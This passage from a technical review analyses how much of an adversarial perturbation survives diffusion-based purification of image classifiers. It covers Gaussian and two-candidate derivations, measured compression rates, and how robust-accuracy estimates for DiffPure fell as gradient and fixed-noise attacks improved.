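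The directions with large multipliers tend to be meaningful changes to the image. Manor and Michaeli computed the leading eigenvectors for a network that denoises photographs of faces. Their procedure starts with random directions, nudges the noisy image a little along each, records how the output changes, and uses those changes as the next directions. Repeating this finds the directions in which a nudge passes through the denoiser best. These directions changed the colour of a moustache, the thickness of the lips and how far the mouth was open. A small perturbation that looks like a slightly more open mouth would therefore pass through the denoiser, while pixel-level static would not.

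The formula is a first-order approximation, and the measured CIFAR-10 perturbations, at about 6.3 noise standard deviations, are not especially small. Manor and Michaeli's results show what comes next. In one dimension, with m₂ and m₃ the variance and the third central moment of x₀ given the noisy value, and with the noisy value on the unshrunken scale,

residual shift = m₂·δ/σ² + m₃·δ²/(2σ⁴) + …

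The second term matters when the plausible originals are lopsided around their average. If their distribution is Gaussian, m₃ and all later corrections are zero, so the first term is exact. The exact shift is always (ᾱ/(1−ᾱ)) · C̄ · δ, where C̄ is the covariance averaged along the straight path from x_t to x_t + √ᾱ·δ. An ideal denoiser therefore cannot shift the output against δ, even when δ is large.

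The covariance also affects the attack. By the chain rule, an attacker who differentiates the classifier's loss through an ideal one-step purifier obtains the gradient of the classifier alone multiplied by (ᾱ/(1−ᾱ))·Cov[x₀ | x_t]. The purifier applies the same matrix to the perturbation, so directions that the denoiser would erase drop out of the gradient, and the attacker's perturbation budget goes to directions that survive. An attacker who ignores the purifier uses most of the budget on changes that the purifier removes. On CIFAR-10, Li, Sun and colleagues found that DiffPure kept 90.16% accuracy against perturbations they had built for the classifier alone, but 42.2% against perturbations built with gradients through the whole purifier. Filtering may not explain the whole gap, since an attack through the purifier can also exploit the denoising network's errors.

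### Gaussian data

If clean images form a Gaussian cloud, every quantity above has a closed form. Take one direction in which the clean images have variance λ, on the scale from −1 to 1. Given x_t, the remaining variance of x₀ in that direction is λ(1−ᾱ)/(ᾱλ + 1−ᾱ). Multiplying by ᾱ/(1−ᾱ) gives the share of δ that is left:

r = ᾱλ / (ᾱλ + 1−ᾱ) = λ / (λ + σ²)

For a Gaussian cloud of images, the fraction of a shift that survives denoising is the same for perturbations of any size. Half of the shift survives in a direction where the images have the same variance as the noise, which is about 0.12 at t* = 0.1.

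A purifier that takes many small steps gives the same share or a larger one, depending on the sampler. On the unshrunken scale, where u is the noisy image divided by √ᾱ_t and s is its effective noise, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Purification*, write the deterministic process as

du = −s·score(u, s)·ds

For a Gaussian cloud with mean zero and variance λ, the score at noise level s is −u/(λ + s²). The deterministic process therefore follows du/ds = s·u/(λ + s²), and its solution is proportional to √(λ + s²). As s falls from σ to 0, any difference between two runs shrinks by the factor √(λ/(λ + σ²)), which is √r. The random process gives the score twice the weight and adds fresh noise. When two runs share that noise, it cancels in their difference, which is then proportional to λ + s² and shrinks by the factor r. In the Gaussian case this factor is the same for every draw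 of the noise, so it also applies to the average over draws.

| Data variance λ | One-step or random, t* = 0.1 | Deterministic, t* = 0.1 | One-step or random, t* = 0.3 | Deterministic, t* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.007 | 0.08 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.0001 | 0.008 |

At DiffPure's usual setting for CIFAR-10, denoising leaves a perturbation almost unchanged in a direction with λ = 1, but almost entirely removes one of the same length in a direction with λ = 0.0001.

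The deterministic sampler, DDIM, keeps more of the perturbation δ because each step adds the predicted noise back at a reduced scale, including any part of δ that the network mistook for noise. The random sampler instead adds fresh noise, which contains none of δ. Liu and Wei also found that DDIM preserves more of a small perturbation than DDPM in real purifiers. Li, Sun and colleagues reported accuracies consistent with this, 45.83% with the random sampler and 41.21% with DDIM, both with 100 steps. But randomness also makes an attack harder to optimise, so the difference in accuracy may not be due to the remaining shift alone.

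Other results fit the Gaussian case less well. It predicts that a single DDIM step leaves a share r of the shift and that 100 steps leave close to √r, or 8% and 28% for λ = 0.01. Yet robust accuracy was almost the same for both. One-step outputs are blurrier, which may offset the benefit of the smaller shift, but nobody has shown that this explains the similar accuracy. The figures in the table are best used as a guide to which directions survive, not as forecasts for a real network.

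How much of a perturbation δ survives depends on how much of it lies in on-manifold directions. Suppose a tenth of its squared length lies in on-manifold directions with λ = 1 and the rest in off-manifold directions with λ = 0.0001. With the random sampler at t* = 0.1, the residual shift is then about 28% as long as δ and almost entirely on-manifold, so its direction differs from that of δ.

Liu and Wei simulated this in a simpler setting, with data in a Gaussian cloud that had the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. The cloud was wide in only 40 of them, in line with estimates they cite of roughly 30 to 45 intrinsic dimensions for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They then let a random perturbation follow the score. It first shrank at the off-manifold rate, since almost all of it was off-manifold, and later at the on-manifold rate, because mostly the on-manifold part was left. On average, a random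 perturbation has 40/3,072, or 1.3%, of its squared length in the wide directions, which makes that part about 11% as long as the whole. An attacker can choose a perturbation with a larger share in those directions.

In real diffusion models Liu and Wei saw a similar transition, but with systematic departures from the Gaussian prediction. They concluded that a Gaussian may describe the distribution of images close to the manifold poorly. Their analysis of a single DDPM step does not depend on that assumption. If nudging x_t along an eigenvector of the noise predictor's Jacobian changes the predicted noise by a factor κ per unit, the step multiplies the shift by

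(1/√α)·(1 − κ·(1−α)/√(1−ᾱ_t))

where α is 1 − β for that step. When κ is near 0, the network takes the whole nudge for picture and the shift stays. When κ = 1/√(1−ᾱ_t), the network takes the whole nudge for noise. Even then no single step removes it. Multiplying the steps together shows that, relative to the picture, the shift falls in proportion to the variance of the effective noise. Starting from step 100, a fully off-manifold shift is still at 26% of its size by step 50 and reaches zero only with the last step.

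Attacks restricted to ℓ∞ budgets can also shift a picture along the wide directions. For example, an attack with a budget of 8/255 can raise every colour value by the full 8/255. If the average brightness of pictures varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, the variance in that direction is 3,072 × 0.2², or about 123, because all the colour values move together. The share of the shift left at t* = 0.1 is then 99.9%. A uniform change in brightness rarely fools a classifier, but an ideal denoiser keeps it because pictures naturally vary in brightness. The same reasoning may explain why DiffPure cannot repair colour corruptions.

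### Two candidate images

The Gaussian cloud has no gaps in it. Real images fall into classes, and between a cat and a dog lie many pictures that nobody would photograph. The opposite extreme to the cloud is a world with two clean images, x₁ and x₂. Given a noisy picture, the ideal denoiser has to weigh one against the other, and the weighting factor from Bayes' rule says how a perturbation tips the scales. It changes the log-odds of x₁ against x₂ by

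ᾱ·⟨δ, x₁ − x₂⟩ / (1−ᾱ)

Only the component of δ along the line between the two images can shift the denoised result. The denoiser completely removes any component at right angles to that line, however large it is.

The smallest example is a one-pixel image that is black (−1) or white (+1) equally often, a data set that Li, Chen and colleagues analyse. The ideal one-step estimate for a noisy value u is tanh(u/σ²), a smooth curve from −1 to +1. In the deterministic process, no path can cross zero, so every positive value ends at white and every negative value at black. The random process ends at white with probability (1 + tanh(u/σ²))/2.

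Take σ = 0.5 and a perturbation of −0.2. If the noisy value was 0.9, the attack moves it to 0.7 and the one-step estimate goes from 0.999 to 0.993. With the deterministic process the output does not change at all. If the noisy value was 0.1, the attack moves it to −0.1, and the result depends heavily on the purifier:

- The one-step estimate goes from 0.38 to −0.38, a change nearly four times as large as the perturbation.
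- The deterministic process switches from white to black, a change ten times as large.
- The random process, with the same fresh noise in both runs, switches from white to black in 38% of runs and gives the same answer in the rest.

So the same perturbation can vanish or grow, depending on where the noise has left the picture. The covariance formula gives the same result. At 0.9, one answer is much more likely than the other, so the variance of x₀ and the multiplier are both almost zero. At zero, the two answers are equally likely, so the variance is 1 and the multiplier is 1/σ² = 4. Manor and Michaeli illustrate a similar point with data drawn from two Gaussian bumps. For certain noisy values, the distribution of plausible originals has two separate peaks, which can be detected from the derivatives of the average but not from the average alone.

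In 3,072 dimensions the distance between the candidates decides the outcome. Let the true image be x₁, let the two images be equally common, and let them lie a distance D apart. The evidence for x₁, in nats, is then

D²/(2σ²) + ⟨δ, x₁ − x₂⟩/σ² + (D/σ)·z

where z is a standard normal variable that stands for the luck of the noise. An attacker who knows both images points δ straight from x₁ to x₂, which makes the middle term as negative as possible, −D·‖δ‖/σ².

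Two unrelated CIFAR-10 pictures are roughly 39 apart on the −1 to 1 scale, if each colour value has a standard deviation of 0.5. At t* = 0.1, the log-odds then favour the true image x₁ over the other image x₂ by about 6,600 nats on average. A perturbation of length 2.15, the figure measured on CIFAR-10, can reduce this by at most 725 nats, so the denoiser returns x₁ and none of the shift remains. If the images are only 4 apart, as two nearly identical pictures might be, the average starts at 69 nats and the perturbation can reduce it by 74. The log-odds then slightly favour x₂ on average. They favour x₂ in about 67% of noise draws, which would almost never happen without the attack.

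When the denoiser picks x₂, the purified image has moved by 4, almost twice the length of δ. The purifier has replaced a small perturbation with a complete, natural-looking version of a different picture. The attacker's threshold is half the distance between the images, plus or minus the blur that the noise adds. It does not depend on how natural δ looks.

*NADD* uses a similar picture with two peaks to illustrate what it calls purification error, in which a sample starts at one peak, receives noise, and ends up at the other after denoising. This can happen without any attack if the noise is strong enough. Li, Chen and colleagues also warn that the deterministic process guarantees only that noisy images as a group map onto clean images as a group.

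Natural images probably combine both extremes, varying smoothly within a class but with gaps between classes. A perturbation can then leave a small on-manifold shift in most images and move the few that were already near a boundary between plausible originals into another class.

### Conditions under which a shift survives

Any one of the following conditions can be enough for a shift to reach the classifier, though whether it then changes the label depends on the classifier:

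1. δ has a component in on-manifold directions.
2. The purification level t* is low.
3. The noisy input is ambiguous, with several different originals still plausible.
4. The learned score is wrong at the shifted input.
5. The reverse process keeps a link to the attacked image.

Even a perfect denoiser can leave part of the shift when the perturbation lies along the data manifold or the input is ambiguous, as the worked examples show. The other conditions need more explanation.

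A low t* preserves image detail, but it also preserves most of the shift, because with little noise the observation x_t is strong evidence for x + δ. In the Gaussian case, the fraction r of the shift that remains approaches 1 for every positive λ as σ goes to zero. Halving a shift in a direction with λ = 1 takes an effective noise of 1, which the common schedule reaches at t* ≈ 0.26, when the image has lost almost 30% of its contrast. Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, describe the low-noise limit for consistency models, which are networks that learn to jump from any point on a deterministic path straight to its clean end. They report that the gap between the outputs for the attacked and the clean input tends to the perturbation. This must happen at very low noise, because such a network returns its input unchanged when the noise is zero.

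Errors in the learned score are harder to bound. The covariance formula describes an ideal denoiser, and *Outlier-robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) notes that the identity behind it does not hold for an arbitrary Jacobian. The Jacobian of a trained network need not be symmetric and may have negative eigenvalues. The network may therefore enlarge a perturbation or change its direction, even when uncertainty about the image does not explain the change.

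A shift can remain even when training error is low. The training loss measures error in the network's outputs, but the remaining shift depends on how those outputs change between two nearby inputs, and a function can be accurate on average and still have the wrong slopes. Meng and colleagues point out that a small loss for the first-order score does not always mean a small error in its derivative, the second-order score. They trained separate networks to estimate the second-order score directly, and these estimates were more accurate than those from differentiating an ordinary score network.

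A noised attacked image could have come from the clean image x, with noise ε + δ/σ in place of ε. This noise has an ordinary length, but its component along δ is about 6.3 standard deviations from zero. A random draw lands that far out along a direction fixed in advance less than once in a billion times. Training on noised copies of x will therefore practically never include x with this noise, so the network's output there has not been corrected. The network may still generalise well, since it has learned from many other images, but an attacker with access to it can search for inputs where it does not.

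A gap remains between noised attacked images and noised clean ones. To address it, Li, Sun and colleagues, and separately Huang and colleagues, train the network on perturbed inputs so that it learns to remove the perturbation δ.

Li, Chen and colleagues instead warn about very low noise, where they say even a slight bias in the predicted score or noise can push the output far from the data. This is doubtful for noise predictors, because the one-step identity multiplies any error in the predicted noise by σ. A fixed error in ε_θ therefore shifts the output less as σ falls, and the warning holds only if the network's errors grow faster than σ shrinks. The better argument against a very low t* is the earlier one, that nothing then leads the denoiser to remove δ.

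The last condition arises from a choice in the design. Some purifiers, among them the guided method of Wang and colleagues, steer the reverse process towards the incoming image, and Zollicoffer and colleagues point out that this image is the adversarial one. In the Gaussian case one can model the pull as extra evidence for x + δ. Suppose this evidence is as strong as the evidence in the noisy picture. It then has the same effect as halving σ², and the share left becomes

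λ / (λ + σ²/2)

For λ = 0.01 at t* = 0.1, the share of the shift that remains rises from 8% to 15%. The pull toward the incoming image restores the perturbation along with the details, because the image contains both. Under the attack of Li, Sun and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the guided purifier had 22.07% robust accuracy, compared with 42.2% for plain DiffPure, and their clean accuracy was nearly the same.

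Guiding denoising with a classifier's prediction can do more harm than guiding it with the image. If the classifier already misclassifies the adversarial image, its gradient points towards the wrong class, and *NADD* describes how this guidance pushes an adversarial sample further from the decision boundary on the wrong side. The perturbation then affects the output through the classifier's error, even if the denoiser alone would have removed δ completely.

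## How much of the perturbation is left in practice?

Trained networks on real images need not behave like ideal denoisers, so the size of the remaining shift has to come from measurement. A purified image differs from the original for two reasons: the purifier alters every image, attacked or not, and part of the perturbation may get through. Write P(x) for the purified version of x, with the purifier's random draws held fixed. Then

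P(x + δ) − x = [P(x) − x] + [P(x + δ) − P(x)]

The left-hand side is the total error, the gap between the purified attacked image and the clean original. The first bracket is the reconstruction error, which the purifier makes even without an attack. The second bracket is the residual shift, and only this term measures how much of δ is left. A purifier that returned its input unchanged would have no reconstruction error and a total error of only ‖δ‖, but it would leave the whole perturbation in place.

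| Quantity | What it compares | Approximate ℓ2 length, CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total error | purified attacked image and clean original | 3.65 |
| Reconstruction error | purified clean image and clean original | 3.6 |
| Residual shift | purified attacked and purified clean image, same noise | 0.24, for random perturbations of length 1.0 |

The lengths are for colour values from 0 to 1 and come from Liu and Wei, who posted a version of the work as *How Do Diffusion Models Improve Adversarial Robustness?* in May 2025. The figure for the reconstruction error is inferred from their measurements on slightly perturbed images.

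### Purified images end up further from the original

Liu and Wei attacked the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images using PGD with a budget of 8/255 and exact gradients through the whole purifier, a standard DDPM with 100 noising and 100 denoising steps. The attacked images were on average 1.08 away from their clean originals. This distance rose to 8.98 after noising and fell to 3.65 after denoising. Denoising therefore removed most of the added noise but left the images more than three times as far from the originals as the attack had. The largest change to any single colour value also grew, from 0.03 to 0.32. Structural similarity, which compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images, fell from 0.965 to 0.796.

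The same thing happened on ImageNet, where the distance for 200 attacked images rose from 3.5 to 17.7. Liu and Wei used a weaker attack there because exact gradients through 150 denoising steps were too computationally demanding.

Very little of this movement depends on the attack. When Liu and Wei replaced the adversarial perturbation with uniform random noise of the same budget, the images started 1.00 from the originals and ended 3.60 away. With larger random perturbations, images that started 4.0, 8.0 and 16.1 away ended 3.8, 5.3 and 9.3 away, respectively. So this purifier brings an image closer to the original only if the perturbation is at least about four times as long as the usual CIFAR-10 attack. Liu and Wei argue that this refutes the idea that purification works by moving attacked images closer to the clean ones.

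That conclusion about distance is right, but distance is a poor test of whether the purifier works. A random sampler with an exact score turns the noisy picture into one random draw from the plausible originals. Given the noisy picture alone, the true image is statistically another draw from the same set. The mean squared distance between two independent draws is twice that between one draw and the average of them all, which is what Tweedie's one-step formula estimates. A flawless DDPM purifier would therefore have twice the mean squared error of Tweedie's estimate, and it would still move most slightly perturbed images farther from their originals.

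The same reasoning gives an estimate of the denoiser's uncertainty. A distance of 3.6 is 13 when squared, so the plausible originals would have a total variance of about half that, or 6.5. The effective noise at t* = 0.1 has a total variance of 89 on this scale. If the network were ideal, about 7% of the noise variance would remain as uncertainty about the image.

Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, found similar damage on ImageNet. Images purified by DiffPure had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a logarithmic measure of the mean squared error) of 25.50 decibels and a structural similarity of 0.73. That ratio corresponds to a typical error of 13 or 14 steps out of 255 per colour value, more than three times the ImageNet attack budget of 4/255. In their example pictures, DiffPure visibly changed the texture of a kiwi, a piece of bread and a strawberry, although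 these images had not been attacked. Their own purifier, which contains no diffusion model and learns directly to turn attacked images back into clean ones, reached 34.80 decibels and 0.93.

A purified image is further from its own original, and it does not necessarily become more like clean images in general. Liu and Wei measured similarity to clean images with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). As noted in the section on noise, FID does not track robust accuracy, and it does not track the residual shift either. They also tested a "reverse-only" purifier, which skips the noising and denoises the input directly. When the starting step for denoising rose from 20 to 150, the FID to clean images rose from 0.150 to 0.201, so the images became less typical, but the share of the perturbation that survived fell by half.

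Liu and Wei also compared the content of images using CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions and so responds mostly to what a picture shows. With DDPM, purification brought attacked images closer to their originals in CLIP's representation for starting steps up to 50, but moved them further away at steps 100 and 150. At the setting DiffPure uses for CIFAR-10, purification therefore increases the distance to the original in both pixels and content.

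### The shift under fixed noise

To isolate the residual shift, Liu and Wei fixed the random seeds of every noising and denoising step. They made randomly perturbed copies of a clean image, at an average distance of 1.004 from it, and purified them all with the same random draws. The purified copies lay only 0.241 from their centre. When each copy got fresh noise instead, the average distance rose to 3.282. Purifying one unchanged input many times with fresh noise gave almost the same spread, so nearly all of that variation came from the purifier's randomness.

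Comparing purified attacked images with purified clean images can therefore be misleading. If the two runs use different noise, the outputs differ by about √2 × 3.28 ≈ 4.6 even when δ is zero. A residual shift of 0.24 is too small to notice in a difference of that size.

The directions in which images move show the same split. Liu and Wei found an average correlation of 0.22 between the purification directions for one image under different noise draws. With the noise fixed, the correlation between the directions for differently perturbed copies was 0.93. This is about what one would expect if all the copies shared one movement of length 3.6 and each also lost its own perturbation of length 1, since 3.6² ≈ 13 and 13/(13 + 1) ≈ 0.93. The purifier moves the whole neighbourhood of an image and also shrinks it.

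Liu and Wei call the amount of shrinking the compression rate, defined as

compression rate = ‖P(x + δ) − P(x)‖ / ‖δ‖

with the same noise in both terms. A rate of 1 means that the shift keeps its full length, and 0 means that nothing is left. They averaged it over random perturbations, which is cheap because it needs no gradients. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 for several purification levels. The last column is a calculation from the DDPM rate: the number of directions, out of 3,072, that a purifier would have to leave untouched to reach the same rate if it erased all the others.

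| Step at which denoising starts | DDPM | Reverse-only | DDIM | Equivalent number of untouched directions (DDPM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.461 | 0.641 | 936 |
| 20 | 0.420 | 0.355 | 0.499 | 542 |
| 50 | 0.299 | 0.248 | 0.364 | 275 |
| 100 | 0.231 | 0.195 | 0.281 | 164 |
| 150 | 0.201 | 0.177 | 0.241 | 124 |

At DiffPure's usual noise level, step 100, a random perturbation keeps 23% of its length with DDPM and 28% with DDIM. Three random seeds gave nearly the same fraction for DDPM (0.2306, 0.2309 and 0.2312). The fraction was also similar for perturbations of 2/255 (0.230) and 16/255 (0.239), which suggests that the purifier responds almost linearly to random perturbations of the usual size. It rose to 0.268 at 32/255. The fraction varied more from image to image, with a standard deviation of about 0.05.

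On ImageNet, the rate was 0.147 for DDPM, 0.165 for the continuous random sampler that DiffPure uses, and 0.337 for DPM-Solver, a fast deterministic sampler, run with 20 steps. On both data sets, the deterministic samplers left more of the perturbation than the random ones, which is consistent with the Gaussian shrinkage formulas in the previous section.

Almost none of the compression comes from the forward process. Liu and Wei put its contribution at no less than about 0.90, but 0.90 is the value of ᾱ at step 100. The correct factor is √ᾱ, or 0.947, and the picture shrinks by the same factor, as explained in the section on noise. The reverse-only purifier provides more direct evidence, since it adds no noise at the start and still compresses more than DDPM at every level.

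The Gaussian model does not easily explain this result. In a Gaussian cloud, the share of a shift that survives does not depend on where the noisy image lies, so leaving out the initial noise should not improve compression. A real denoiser evidently responds more strongly to a perturbation when the image is cleaner than the noise setting implies. Nobody has shown exactly why, but the denoiser's slopes clearly vary with where the noisy image lies.

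In other respects the Gaussian picture does quite well. It predicts that the fraction of a random perturbation's squared length that survives DDIM is the average of the surviving shares r over all directions. That average also equals the denoiser's remaining error as a fraction of the noise variance. The measured DDIM rate of 0.281 gives 7.9% when squared, close to the figure of about 7% obtained separately from the distance to the clean images.

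With DDPM, the perturbation's squared length should instead fall to the average of r², and the measured value is 5.3%. If r were 0.079 in every direction, the average of r² would be only 0.6%. The remaining perturbation must therefore be concentrated in relatively few directions that the denoiser leaves largely intact while suppressing the rest.

Images vary in more directions than the usual estimates of intrinsic dimension suggest. If they varied in only 40 directions and a purifier erased everything else, a random perturbation would keep about 11% of its length at almost any noise level. The measured fraction is twice that at step 100 and five times that at step 10. It keeps falling as the noise rises, so there is no sharp divide between on-manifold and off-manifold directions. Images seem to vary by large amounts in some directions and by moderate amounts in hundreds of others, and stronger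 noise hides more of the moderate ones.

### How the shift shrinks step by step

Liu and Wei also tracked individual perturbations through the denoising process. At each step, they divided the length of the shift after the step by its length before. They plotted this ratio alongside the rate expected for a perturbation in a random direction, which is the previous section's one-step factor with κ replaced by its average over all directions.

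In the early denoising steps, the measured ratio closely matched the expected rate. It then gradually rose above that rate towards the on-manifold value, which is close to 1, because mostly on-manifold components were left. As a result, the later steps did little to shorten the shift.

In the Gaussian simulation from the previous section, the published settings give the narrow directions a standard deviation of 0.01 and use a step size of 0.001. With these values, each step would multiply the off-manifold part by 1 − 0.001/0.0001 = −9 and the simulation would diverge, so 0.01 is presumably the variance. If so, the off-manifold part loses 10% per step and the on-manifold part 0.1%, and the on-manifold part becomes larger after about 21 steps. The transition in the real model and its departures from the Gaussian curve are both consistent with a population of images that has many directions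 of intermediate width.

### From random to adversarial perturbations

These compression rates are all for random perturbations, but attackers choose theirs deliberately. A rate of 0.23 is an average over directions, and the fraction that survives ranges from almost none to nearly all, depending on the direction. A perturbation with three times the usual share of its squared length in the surviving directions would keep 0.231 × √3, or 40%, of its length. An attack that uses gradients through the purifier searches for such perturbations, so the average rate is more likely to understate than overstate how much of a well-made attack remains. Liu and Wei acknowledge that compression is not uniform and give this as one reason why the accuracy predicted from the rate was slightly too high for two of their three samplers.

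In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), a different group, Liu, Liu and colleagues, also gave the attacker the purifier's random draws. They concluded that the purifier's ability to remove perturbations "can be weak".

Work from July 2026 examined what happens at individual colour values. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, drew response maps for eight purifiers, including DiffPure and several other diffusion methods as well as simple filters and JPEG compression. For each image they first averaged ten purified outputs to obtain a baseline. They then added random noise that moved every colour value up or down by 16/255, purified the result ten times and averaged again. They repeated this for five noise patterns and sorted each colour value into one of these groups:

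- Purified: the output stayed within 2/255 of the baseline for all five patterns.
- Smooth: the output always moved by more than 2/255, and always in the same direction, although the input had moved both up and down.
- Sensitive: everything else, where the output still depended on the perturbation or was unstable.

Smooth values were common in the maps, and fully purified values were fewer. If purifiers simply reversed perturbations, most values would be in the purified group. The paper concludes that purification rarely returns a perturbed image to its original state and more often weakens the perturbation by redirecting it. This agrees with the distance measurements, in which purified images end up in a new position.

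For diffusion purifiers, however, some of the smooth group may be an artifact of how the maps are computed. All five responses are differences from the same baseline, so a random error in the baseline pushes all five in the same direction. Suppose the perturbation had no effect on a purifier's output and only sampling noise remained. The baseline would be the highest or lowest of the six averages in a third of cases, and all five responses would then have the same sign. The threshold of 2/255 removes some of these cases, but the ImageNet distances that Liu and Wei measured suggest that an average of ten runs still varies by roughly 3/255 per colour value. This problem does not affect JPEG or a mean filter, which involve no randomness. The maps are therefore good evidence that purifiers do not restore the original, but weaker evidence about how often diffusion redirects a perturbation.

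Some artists and photographers add a "protective perturbation" to their pictures so that an image generator trained on them will produce distorted results. Purification can remove this protection, and Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, looked for ways to preserve it. They plotted 400 DiffPure outputs for clean and protected images at different noise levels. The clean and protected inputs almost coincided on the plot, while the purified versions spread over a much larger area. As the purification level rose, the outputs from clean images became harder to tell apart from the outputs from protected ones.

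This matches both the large random spread and the falling compression rate on CIFAR-10. It is weaker evidence than a measured distance, though, because it comes from t-SNE, which projects high-dimensional data into two dimensions and preserves neighbourhoods better than distances. Two clouds of points that overlap on a t-SNE plot can still differ by a small, consistent shift, and a classifier may respond to that shift.

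A perturbation can also lose its effect while nearly all of it is still there, as the speaker-verification comparison in the section on noise shows. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* reports equal error rates, the error rate at the threshold where a system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects speakers equally often. A 50-step attack raised this rate from 1.25% to 69.35%. A full diffusion purifier with one noising step lowered it to 3.85%, and the noising step alone, without denoising, lowered it to 4.05%. With three noising steps, noising alone did slightly better than the full purifier, at 5.95% against 7.00%. Scaling the recording down as the forward process does, but adding no noise, left the rate at 69.35%.

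The noised recording still contains the full perturbation, apart from that tiny scaling, so its residual shift is close to 100%. Yet the attack mostly failed, because the attackers had optimised it against the unprotected system, and a perturbation tuned to one exact input can stop working when random noise changes that input. Error rates under such an attack therefore do not measure how much of a perturbation a purifier has removed.

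## How much of the measured robustness comes from removing the perturbation?

A purifier can have high measured robust accuracy because it removes most of the perturbation, or because the attack failed to find a perturbation that would have worked. The accuracy alone is not enough to tell which. For DiffPure on CIFAR-10, at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, better attacks have lowered the estimate from about 71% in 2022 to about 46%. When the attacker also knows the purifier's random draws, the robust accuracy of similar purifiers is only about 17% to 24%.

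### Why the first estimates were too high

An attack on a purifier needs the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the input image. At t* = 0.1, computing that gradient requires backpropagating through 100 network evaluations. Storing them all takes an impractical amount of memory, so the early tests approximated the gradient.

The crudest approximation is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the purifier as usual but computes the gradient as if the purifier had returned its input unchanged. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure kept 81.45% accuracy under BPDA. Wang and colleagues, who compared eight purifiers in 2026, explain that BPDA is misleading here because a diffusion purifier alters even clean pictures considerably. JPEG compression and simple filters hardly change a clean picture, so treating them as the identity is nearly right. With BPDA, the gradient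 also still includes directions that the purifier would erase, so the attack wastes part of its perturbation budget on them.

Nie and colleagues avoided that shortcut. They used the adjoint method, which gets the gradient by solving a second differential equation and needs little memory, and they reported 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The adjoint gradient is only as accurate as the numerical solver, though. When Lee and Kim ran the same attack on DiffPure with two kinds of gradient, robust accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients but 46.84% with ordinary back-propagation through a shortened purifier that takes fewer denoising steps. The problem also affects SODEF, a defence without a diffusion model. Its robust accuracy was 57.76% with adjoint gradients, four points above the classifier without SODEF, but 49.28% with exact gradients, four points below it.

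AutoAttack also overstated DiffPure's robustness. Even with the better gradients, DiffPure's accuracy under AutoAttack was 63.60%, 17 points higher than under PGD with averaging over noise. Liu, Liu and colleagues found a bug in the version of AutoAttack meant for random defences. It accepted a perturbation as successful after a single wrong answer, which a random defence can give by chance. They re-evaluated each candidate 20 times and kept the one with the lowest accuracy. DiffPure's accuracy under AutoAttack then fell from 62.11% to 56.25%, almost the same as the 55.96% they measured with PGD.

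The last source of error was using too few noise samples. Each gradient depends on the purifier's random draws, so an attack that uses one draw per step moves erratically. The table compares the estimates.

| Test | Source of the gradient | Noise draws per attack step | Robust accuracy of DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, AutoAttack | adjoint method | 20 in the version for random defences | 70.64% |
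| Liu, Liu and colleagues, PGD | exact | 1 | 69.04% |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues, PGD | exact | 10 | 55.96% |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues, PGD with ten times the steps | exact | 20 | 48.93% |
| Lee and Kim, PGD | shortened purifier | 20 | 46.84% |
| Li, Sun and colleagues, PGD | exact | 20 | 45.83% |

The estimates have more or less settled. Li, Sun and colleagues got 45.64% when they doubled the number of draws and 46.16% when they doubled the number of steps instead. They tested on 512 images, for which sampling error alone is about two points, so these figures are indistinguishable from each other and from Lee and Kim's 46.84%. When Li, Sun and colleagues reran Lee and Kim's test, they got 51.13%, which fairly indicates how far two careful evaluations can differ.

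The correction was much smaller for the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Nie and colleagues had reported 78.58%, while Lee and Kim measured 79.45%, and Liu, Liu and colleagues measured 75.78%. Perturbations of ℓ2 length 0.5 are less than half as long as those measured under the ℓ∞ budget, so DiffPure seems to have been robust to small perturbations all along.

### The fixed-noise test

An attack that averages over the noise plateaus at about 46%. This may be because the purifier has removed the rest of the perturbation, or because averaging cannot find a better attack direction. The fixed-noise test distinguishes between these possibilities by giving the purifier the same random draws during the attack and the evaluation. This makes the purifier deterministic, so the attacker's gradient is the gradient of the exact function being evaluated.

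The idea began as a check on attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises evaluators of a random defence to fix one random draw first. If the attack fails even then, it is probably faulty. Once the attack works, they can gradually restore the randomness and confirm that the success rate falls. Liu and Wei, and independently Liu, Liu and colleagues, adapted this check to measure the purifier.

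Liu and Wei ran the test on both data sets:

| Data set and purifier noise | Clean accuracy | Attack with one draw per step | Attack averaged over 15 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fresh noise | 86.0% | 71.9% | 59.3% |
| CIFAR-10, fixed noise | 85.8% | 23.7% | not needed |
| ImageNet, fresh noise | 67.2% | 63.7% | 59.0% |
| ImageNet, fixed noise | 68.5% | 29.5% | not needed |

Holding the noise fixed left clean accuracy almost unchanged but lowered robust accuracy by 48 points on CIFAR-10 and 34 points on ImageNet. The ImageNet figures come from BPDA, so the remaining 29.5% robust accuracy is probably still an overestimate.

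Liu, Liu and colleagues asked which random draws matter. They attacked a DDPM purifier on CIFAR-10 and varied what the attacker knew:

| Random draws the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| The noise of the forward process | 45.41% |
| The noise of the reverse process | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

An attacker who knows only the forward noise gains about two points, and one who knows only the reverse noise gains twelve. Most of the robustness disappears only when the attacker knows all the noise. In a check using DDIM, whose reverse process has no randomness, nearly all the robustness disappeared once the attacker knew the forward noise. Liu and Wei likewise measured only 10.9% robustness for DDIM with fixed noise.

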